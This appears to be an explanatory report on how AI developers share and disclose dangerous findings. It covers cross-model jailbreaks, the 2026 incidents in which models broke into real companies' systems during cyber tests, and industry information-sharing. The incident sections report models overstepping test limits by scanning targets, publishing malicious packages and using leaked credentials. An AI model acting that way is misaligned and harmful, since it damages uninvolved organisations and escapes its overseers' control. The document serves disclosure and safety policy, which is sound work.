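# Coordinated Review and Disclosure of Dangerous Findings Held by Several AI Developers

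## What is a dangerous finding, and why do several developers hold the same one?

A dangerous finding is a result about an AI system that could help someone cause serious harm if its details spread. It may be a way around a chatbot's safeguards, or a test result showing that a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. AI developers, the firms that test their models and independent researchers often discover the same finding separately, and each then has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell and when to publish. Coordinated review and disclosure means making those decisions together. The method comes largely from software security, where it has been used for decades. Its use in AI is recent and patchy, and parts of it are still proposals.

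By March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security weaknesses to the companies concerned, had received two reports of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. The first worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the second, reported by a different person, worked on seven of the eight. Neither needed much rewording between services. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice and X 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies.

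Only DeepSeek has a statement on that list, and it disputed the label because it considered the problem an ordinary jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Elsewhere in the same notice, the centre wrote that "various affected vendors" had supplied statements and altered their services, which is hard to reconcile with its own company-by-company record.

A researcher who reports a finding directly to a developer may get no substantive response. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. His evidence included redacted output on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply.

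### Flaws, incidents and findings

Security specialists and safety engineers use several overlapping terms for problems with a system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reporting problems with AI systems, defines four of them. A flaw, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a hazard in exactly the same words; security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The jailbreaks of 2025 exposed a flaw, which most security staff would also call a vulnerability, though DeepSeek disagreed. If a criminal had used one of the jailbreaks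 to produce working malware, that would have been an incident.

A finding is knowledge of a system's weaknesses, behaviour or capabilities, together with the evidence for it. Any organisation that has the finding is a holder, whether it made the discovery or heard of it from someone else. An affected party is an organisation whose systems or users the finding puts at risk, and it may not know about the finding. An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information, and here it comes more from the finding than from the flaw. A developer can fix the flaw in its own model and still hold a dangerous finding if the same input works on a competitor's model.

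Writers use "universal" in two senses. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, but it may work on only one developer's model. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that affect many AI systems.

### Three kinds of dangerous finding

Dangerous findings concern weaknesses in safeguards, dangerous capabilities, or unsafe behaviour that people observe in tests or in use. All differ from the ordinary software bugs that the security industry built its practices around. In the simplest case, a bug is a fault in particular lines of code that one company maintains and can patch, and users can check the version number to see whether they have the repaired copy.

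Safeguard weaknesses come closest to that pattern. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its reasoning. They belong to an identifiable developer, who can usually act once it knows of a jailbreak. But it is hard to say exactly what is broken and when it has been fixed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that vulnerabilities in a machine-learning model are harder to pin down than those in ordinary software because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. They can still be easy to exploit. The same input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Longpre and colleagues add that most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where outsiders often cannot see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a problem after the developer has changed something.

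Developers and researchers also disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's position that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and do not suit a disclosure programme. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Test results from successive versions of one model give some support to each side. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks expert testers found in biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four fields tested stayed comparable or rose.

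With a dangerous capability, there may be no bug to patch. A model that can find security holes in software may be working exactly as its developer intended, and defenders can use the same skill as attackers. The developer can restrict access, add safeguards or hold the model back, but none of these removes the capability. It is also less clear who owns the finding, because an attacker or a government may learn something about every model of similar strength from a test result on one company's model. The danger of a jailbreak depends on the capability behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026. They attribute this in one passage to an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks, and in another to the model's reported cyber capabilities.

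Unsafe behaviour covers harmful things a model does without being asked to. In July 2026 Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during computer security exercises that should have been closed. An outside firm, Irregular, had helped to provide the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic notes that the models lacked the misuse filters and monitoring of the public versions but did have their usual safety training. At least two things may need fixing, the test environment and whatever led the models to carry on against real targets, and cutting the internet connection fixes only the first. The record of such a run can also be dangerous. Meta said that in a similar case its model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third party's service, so a full transcript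 could reveal a weakness in a company that had no part in the test.

### The organisations involved

Developers build the models and are usually the only ones who can change them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lets developers share information with each other. Government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and help developers strengthen them. Private and non-profit outside evaluators do similar work. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* calls in-house testers first-party, evaluators under contract to the developer second-party, and other outside evaluators third-party. Coordinators receive findings, contact affected parties and manage the timetable, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since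 1988.

### Why findings overlap

The most direct reason several developers hold the same finding is that a weakness in one model is often present in another. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats transfer between models as a reason for coordinated disclosure, since several parties may be involved in the fix. The broadest public example is the 2025 jailbreaks, which affected eight services with near-identical wording, though the CERT Coordination Center gave no success rates and listed the status of most of the companies as unknown.

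Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give a more exact count in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their non-profit, FAR.AI, ran the same jailbreaks against four leading models in July 2026. The tests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field. Of 1,000 jailbreaks that software assembled at random, 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an experienced tester built by hand, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

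Of the 500 jailbreaks, which the tester had not tuned to any particular model, 385 succeeded on Grok and 269 fell short on Gemini. Even if all 269 were among Grok's 385 successes, that would leave at least 116 that were universal on both models. (This minimum is calculated from the published totals, and a given jailbreak may have worked in one field on Grok and in another on Gemini.) The true overlap could well be larger, because the automated graders tended to miss successes. In a sample that people checked by hand, the graders had missed about a quarter of the real successes on Gemini.

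The two zeros matter as much as the 116, because they show that jailbreaks which transferred between two models with weak safeguards did not transfer to two with stronger ones. A developer therefore has to test a rival's jailbreak on its own model to know whether it works there. The zeros do not show that the stronger models are immune. Timm and colleagues left out jailbreaks that adapt to the target as they go, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). This is limited evidence of overlap, since each model could have a different vulnerability.

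The FAR.AI study also suggests how separate teams could find the same jailbreak independently. Its testers combined 67 basic techniques, most of which they had adapted from published papers, public code and online forums that anyone else can use.

Capability tests probably also lead developers to similar findings. Developers and government institutes run similar biology and cybersecurity tests on models that reach similar levels within months of each other. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That developers get matching results is an inference from how testing works, and the public record contains much less about matching capability results than about matching jailbreaks.

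Developers can also hold the same finding because they share an evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have worked on safeguards with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads this testing at the UK institute, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has worked with most of the leading developers. An evaluator with several clients may be the first to see that two of them have the same problem, and may also cause it. Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the tests that had run with an open internet connection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Pardesi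 and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Irregular says that it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the incidents in late July, but the four disclosed them separately, with Google last. Constantin (2026) gives the interval in her headline, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Anthropic, however, seems to have informed Irregular, having found the incidents itself on 24 July and notified the firm on the 27th. OpenAI's disclosure of a different event, in which its models had accessed the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, had prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In early August it was still unclear whether the list of affected clients was complete. Martin (2026), in *Irregular,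 firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the firm directly and got no answer.

Several developers can also hold the same finding because an outsider reported it to more than one of them. FAR.AI, for example, sent frontier developers an unredacted version of its study before publishing. But many researchers tell only one developer, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. Contracts can also limit sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who submit jailbreaks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons-related findings must sign non-disclosure agreements that do not clearly permit them to warn a second company. A newer Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 expressly permits such warnings.

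### Coordinated disclosure

Software security developed a procedure for such situations called coordinated disclosure. Someone who discovers a weakness reports it privately to the company responsible, and nobody publishes it during an embargo that gives the company time to fix it. The finding is then published so that users and other researchers can learn from the case. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) likewise describes public disclosure as conditional on the vendor having received a report and had sufficient time to act on it. The embargo traditionally lasted a few months, during which the discoverer could still privately warn other affected parties. When many companies share a weakness, a coordinator contacts them all and manages the timetable so that no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

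Each of those steps becomes harder when the finding concerns several AI models. The private report has to reach companies whose models the discoverer may not have tested, some companies may take longer than others to fix the problem or never fix it completely, and the first company to publish can expose the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that in September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed reward programmes for safeguard bypasses, and listed how to handle attacks that transfer across models among the questions that still needed research.

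## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone?

When five developers hold the same finding, any one of them can publish it, and nobody can take the details back afterwards. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013; final version in *Social Epistemology*, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which several agents all want what is best for everyone and each can take a step that would affect the others. If each agent acts on its own judgement, the step goes ahead more often than it should. This happens even when every agent is careful, because every judgement contains some error, and the agent whose error makes the step look best is the one that acts.

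*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The entry on the unilateralist's curse on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists examples such as leaking information about weapons technology and introducing rabbits to Australia.

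### A worked example

Suppose that publishing a certain finding would do more harm than good, and call its true value −1. The holders do not know this value. Each makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Bostrom and colleagues.)

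A single holder publishes only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time, and stays quiet the other 84%. If five holders make independent errors, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.8413⁵, or about 42%, so at least one publishes 58% of the time. The chance of publication rises from 29% with two holders to 82% with ten, even though each holder's judgement is as good as a single holder's.

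Requiring holders to agree before publishing makes harmful publication less likely, but it also blocks some useful publication. The table gives the chance that five holders publish under different rules, first when the true value of publication is −1 and then when it is +1.

| Rule | Publication is harmful (−1) | Publication is useful (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can publish | 58% | over 99% |
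| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | about 0.01% | 42% |

If all five developers have to agree before publishing, they block a useful publication 58% of the time. A developer that can veto publication can therefore do as much damage as one that can publish alone.

All of this assumes that the holders' errors are independent. If the five relied on the same outside evaluator and the same assumptions about attackers, they could all make the same mistake. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would behave like one holder, with a 16% chance of publishing something harmful and a 16% chance of blocking something useful, whatever the voting rule. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the chance that at least one of the five publishes a harmful finding is about 41%, and the chance that a unanimity rule blocks a useful one is the same. Real developers'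 errors are probably partly correlated, because they share evaluators and read the same research but have different commercial interests and different exposure to any given flaw. Correlation makes the curse milder but also makes consultation less useful, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that everyone shares.

### Proposed remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. According to the EA Forum's entry, members of a group could follow it by setting up a joint decision procedure, deliberating before anyone acts, or adopting a norm of deferring to the others.

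In the worked example, deliberation does slightly better than a vote. If the five holders pool their estimates and act on the average, their independent errors partly cancel out, and they publish a harmful finding about 1% of the time and a useful one about 99% of the time. A holder that cannot talk to the others can still require a higher estimate before it publishes. If each of the five published only when its estimate was above roughly 0.83, the chance that anyone published a harmful finding would fall back to 16%, and at least one would still publish a useful finding more than 98% of the time. But a holder needs to know roughly how many others have the finding to set that threshold, and AI developers often don't know this.

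*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people are wrong to treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects any group of agents, since agents who understand their own fallibility become more cautious and suffer less from it. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it helps only if developers actually discount their own estimates.

A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The objection has some force for AI findings, because a developer may ignore private reports until somebody publishes, and a rule of deferring to the group would protect that developer. It is weaker against consultation, since each holder can still publish afterwards. In practice, a holder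 can also warn the other affected developers privately, an option the basic model leaves out. A private warning carries much less risk than publishing, and the curse applies to it only if it leaks.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

The risk of waiting depends partly on whether somebody else, perhaps an attacker, will make the same discovery in the meantime. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often more than one party discovered the same vulnerability in ordinary software. The overall rate was 12.7%, above the 1% to 9% that earlier work had reported. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for the Android operating system between 2016 and 2017. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the original vulnerability's disclosure.

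The research organisation RAND examined a different set of flaws, described in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. These flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to RAND's press release as quoted by the security company Flashpoint. The two groups presented their work together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017), where RAND's slides describe the rate of rediscovery as relatively low but not zero.

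The gap most likely exists because the groups sampled different flaws, though this is an inference. RAND's data covered privately held flaws, some of them still secret, and a flaw that stays secret for years is probably one that few other people come across. Chrome and Android, by contrast, are popular products that many researchers examine at the same time. The headline figures also measure different things, including an average lifetime, a yearly risk and a share of a whole dataset.

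Neither result settles how long a holder should wait. The RAND slides in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* explain how low rediscovery rates can support keeping a flaw secret. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects users only a little, and if they are hard to find, other people are unlikely to find this one. The slides also give the opposing view that any chance of rediscovery may be too risky. A universal jailbreak assembled from public techniques, like those FAR.AI tested, probably resembles a Chrome bug more than a closely guarded zero-day. If so, its holder would have less time before someone else finds it than RAND's average suggests.

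Both studies also predate AI systems that can search for flaws on their own. Such systems could raise the rate of rediscovery considerably, because many people can run the same model on the same code. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* provides a little evidence for this from 2026. It reports that several AI models attacked the same real website during tests, and that most frontier models could easily exploit the site because it lacked several common protections. This was not independent rediscovery in the 2017 sense, because the test had given the models a fictional company name that matched the website's, and Irregular did not say that they all used the same weakness.

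### The test breaches of summer 2026

Those attacks were among the breaches during Irregular's tests that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed one after another. The four developers had overlapping findings, and each decided for itself what to say about them and when.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's models broke into or ran code on real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security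 company. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It notified Irregular on 27 July and published on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed anything. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the review.

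OpenAI's account followed on 4 August. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had notified it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and had also told it about related incidents at other developers. Meta made its statement the next day, after The Information had reported the breach. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta did not say when Irregular had told it.

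Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini got in by guessing a password. It entered the other two with login details it found in public repositories. Google said nothing publicly until Friday 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said Google had made sure the three organisations knew, though the quotation in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* gives no date for this.

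| Developer | Earliest breach with a public date | How it learned | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Its own review, 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | None given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | None given | From Irregular, date not given | 5 August, the day of a press report |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

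The January date in the table comes from a fourth Anthropic incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found the incident in August, after the open connection had gone unnoticed for about six months, and disclosed it in September.

### Did the breaches have the same cause?

The developers' own statements largely confirm that Irregular was involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named it, and Anthropic has since said that one partner built the tests behind all four of its incidents. Google's Adkins mentioned only a "training partner", but according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular's spokesperson confirmed that Google's case was the same problem.

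"The same problem" may not cover everything that went wrong. The accounts describe at least two faults. The tests had an internet connection they should not have had, and in some of them the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The first fault appears throughout the published accounts. The name clash appears in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, OpenAI's case and one of Google's three breaches, but Anthropic's other incidents from July happened differently. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the name clash, which is the focus of most of its post.

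Breaches that look similar can also have different causes. OpenAI's statement of 4 August covered a second set of events, at the UK's AI Security Institute, where staff had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause. Anyone who had grouped these events with Irregular's would have looked for a faulty connection that did not exist. OpenAI also treats the breach of Hugging Face as separate from both.

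The institute detected the activity on 28 July, informed OpenAI on 3 August and reported publicly on 4 August, the same day as OpenAI. Within a week, the public knew that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved. The clients of Irregular, the other evaluator, took seven weeks to reach the same point.

### Would earlier sharing have helped?

Sharing the finding could not have prevented any breach dated before the review, because nobody had noticed those breaches yet. The evidence was in the test logs, but it was rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, about one in 23,500, led to a breach. Irregular reported a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and noted that the problem usually arose hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security monitoring was little help, because it flags attacks and these exercises consist of attacks. Earlier checks of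 the connection would probably have helped more than any agreement between developers.

Publication did help in one respect. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic's review, which led Irregular to warn other clients. If OpenAI had waited for every developer to agree to a joint announcement, the connection might have stayed open for longer. The right-hand column of the worked example shows this situation, in which publication is useful and a veto causes harm.

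Private warnings spread fairly quickly once Anthropic had identified the breaches. Irregular heard three days later, and OpenAI two days after that. A direct message from Anthropic to other developers on 24 July might still have helped, because Irregular's other clients could have been running tests that weekend without knowing about the connection. Neither Anthropic's nor Irregular's account establishes whether they were. Irregular says it had fixed the issue before Anthropic published, so the same connection probably did not stay open throughout the weeks before the public announcement.

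The silence mattered more to outsiders trying to understand the problem. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported complaints from security experts that the post left key questions unanswered. The post did not give the total number of incidents. A contractor that waits for each client to comment in effect gives every client a veto over part of the contractor's account, and the client with the least to gain from publicity can hold up the rest.

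Google did not announce its three cases because it judged that its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini had stopped by itself each time before doing further damage, and Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's conduct and its developer's intentions. Anthropic had also reported a model that stopped, but when Anthropic later tested this by re-running the model from various points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. Gemini may stop more reliably, but three cases are not enough to show that.

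Anthropic changed its mind about its other models too. In July it considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had found that the models tended to misread evidence that the internet was real, and that Mythos 5 in particular kept taking harmful actions when researchers made the evidence clearer. The company said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Irregular, by contrast, maintained that the name-clash incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour.

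A joint review could have tested that claim. Several developers' models had taken the same kind of test, with the same fault, and some stopped while others did not. Comparing their transcripts might have shown whether the difference came from the models, the instructions or chance. Each developer had only its own part of the evidence, and by reviewing it separately they repeated much of the same work. There is also some direct evidence that preparing material for an outsider helps. In August, Anthropic staff were assembling files for METR, a non-profit evaluator that was to investigate the breaches, when they noticed that their first search had missed a set of transcripts. This led to the discovery of the January incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

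METR's investigation covers Anthropic's four incidents, and no comparable review of all four developers has appeared. In a 31 August post about attacks on its systems, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The remedies were also piecemeal. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests and promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept practices that include verifying before each evaluation that the test environment is closed, telling the model explicitly which targets it may attack, and monitoring runs as they happen (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI announced a review of its own approach and a plan to bring together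 developers, evaluators and government institutes. Politicians also dealt with the companies one at a time. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning the company's containment and monitoring, even though the faulty connection had affected three of its competitors.

An evaluator with several clients may now have to satisfy several sets of rules. Irregular itself has asked for clearer ways to coordinate between organisations and for an agreed framework for sharing transcripts that is in place before the next incident.

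## What do AI developers already share with one another?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, the four developers involved in the test breaches of summer 2026, already had an agreement to share dangerous findings when the breaches became known. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed the agreement in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in summer 2025, and in 2026 they and Google began planning a joint standards body.

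### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its information-sharing agreement is narrower. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member firm signed it, and they share the information only with one another. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six of its members for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

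xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, although the jailbreaks of 2025 affected both and xAI's Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests. A member that discovers a jailbreak can use the agreement to warn five other companies, but it would have to find some other way to warn xAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a scheme for sharing three categories of information about frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI models.

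| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into models without permission or to manipulate them | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
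| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy |

Dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards each have a category here, but unsafe behaviour has no category of its own. A model that attacks a real company during a test might count under "model autonomy". The open internet connection in Irregular's tests is harder to place, because it was a fault in the test environment, not in a model. It is not public whether anyone used the Forum's channel to warn other members about the breaches.

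Sharing is voluntary under what Meserole calls a "side agreement", and he mentions no deadline for passing on a finding and no penalty for withholding one. The Forum limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety. Its staff spent about a year working with the members' lawyers and technical experts to decide what the firms could share and to set up legal protections. The firms needed these protections partly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

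The Frontier Model Forum had also tried the smaller measure of briefing members on each other's publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. This resembles the first step of coordinated disclosure, but the Forum did not say how long before publication the other firms heard.

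### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the main public record of the agreement's use. It reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", which are collections of known jailbreaks that a competitor can try on its own models. According to the update, these exchanges had helped firms make their models safer.

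The Forum wrote that members had shared the information the agreement covers, which should include threats and capabilities too, but nearly all of its examples are about weaknesses and defences. Capability results are probably harder to share because a test result can reveal how strong an unreleased model is, which a competitor would want to know for reasons unrelated to safety.

Members have also produced some material together. The Forum used the shared information to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and to build datasets for testing models. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from a legitimate user or an attacker, such as a question about a virus that a vaccine researcher might also ask. The Forum has separately drafted reporting tiers for biological safety tests. In late 2026 it released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks,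 which it hopes developers will all use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

These are useful for a joint review, since companies that ask their models the same questions and rate the answers on the same scale can compare results. Whether members hold such reviews is not public. The Forum's word "shared" could mean that a company sends a file to five others and hears nothing back, or that a group tries the same jailbreak on every member's models and agrees on how serious it is.

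Outsiders also don't know how many findings members have shared with one another, how quickly the recipients responded, or whether any firm has refused to share a finding or act on one. The claim that sharing made models safer comes from the Forum, which the industry funds, and outsiders can't check it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the contents of a jailbreak repository would defeat its purpose, and publishing how many reports each company makes might discourage the firms that report most. A yearly total for the whole group and a typical response time would reveal much less and at least show whether members use the agreement often.

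In February 2026 the Forum said that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and would set up channels to governments and others as needed. Four months later, Meserole named only the members as parties to the agreement. He told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. But under separate arrangements, several companies could report the same finding to the government at different times and in different words, and the government would have to work out that the reports matched.

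He also asked that channels favour "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings do not get lost among technical details. That is sensible advice for a recipient with few staff, but it has a drawback when findings overlap, because a weakness that looks minor to each of three companies may look more serious to someone who sees all three reports.

### Model copying

In 2026 the press reported that members were also using the Forum to counter the copying of their models, which the industry calls adversarial distillation. Someone sends a very large number of prompts to a company's model, in breach of its terms of service, and trains another model on the answers.

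Meserole presented this kind of copying to Congress as a security threat. The copy gains many of the original's abilities but not its safeguards, so a foreign rival could build up its cyber capabilities by copying, and state-linked attackers could then use those capabilities. If the developer of the copy releases it openly, criminals can use it too.

This is a reasonable safety argument, but copying also takes customers from the original developer, so members would want to stop it even if copied models did no harm. They have no such motive to share jailbreaks, since doing so gives competitors free help with their products.

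The agreement's text has not changed to accommodate copying. Its definition of threats already includes unauthorised access to models, which arguably covers mass copying through accounts that break the provider's rules. Warnings about copying are harder to reconcile with the Forum's promise of a narrow scope, because a copied model that is good only at writing advertisements does not endanger public safety. But the same accounts and methods may also produce a copy that can find security holes in software, so members could not easily limit their warnings to the dangerous cases.

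Members may be unsure how much they can legally share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and said in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also cites material on distillation that Google and OpenAI each published on 12 February 2026 and that Anthropic published on 23 February. The three companies published separately even though their commercial interests largely coincide on this threat.

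The evidence therefore suggests that the agreement now serves a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. It does not show whether copying has displaced other work, because the Forum has not published how much of what members exchange concerns copying.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. On 27 August they published separate reports under almost the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

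| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, ability to undermine oversight |
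| Better results | Claude generally followed the right instruction when two conflicted | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall |
| Worse results | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests |

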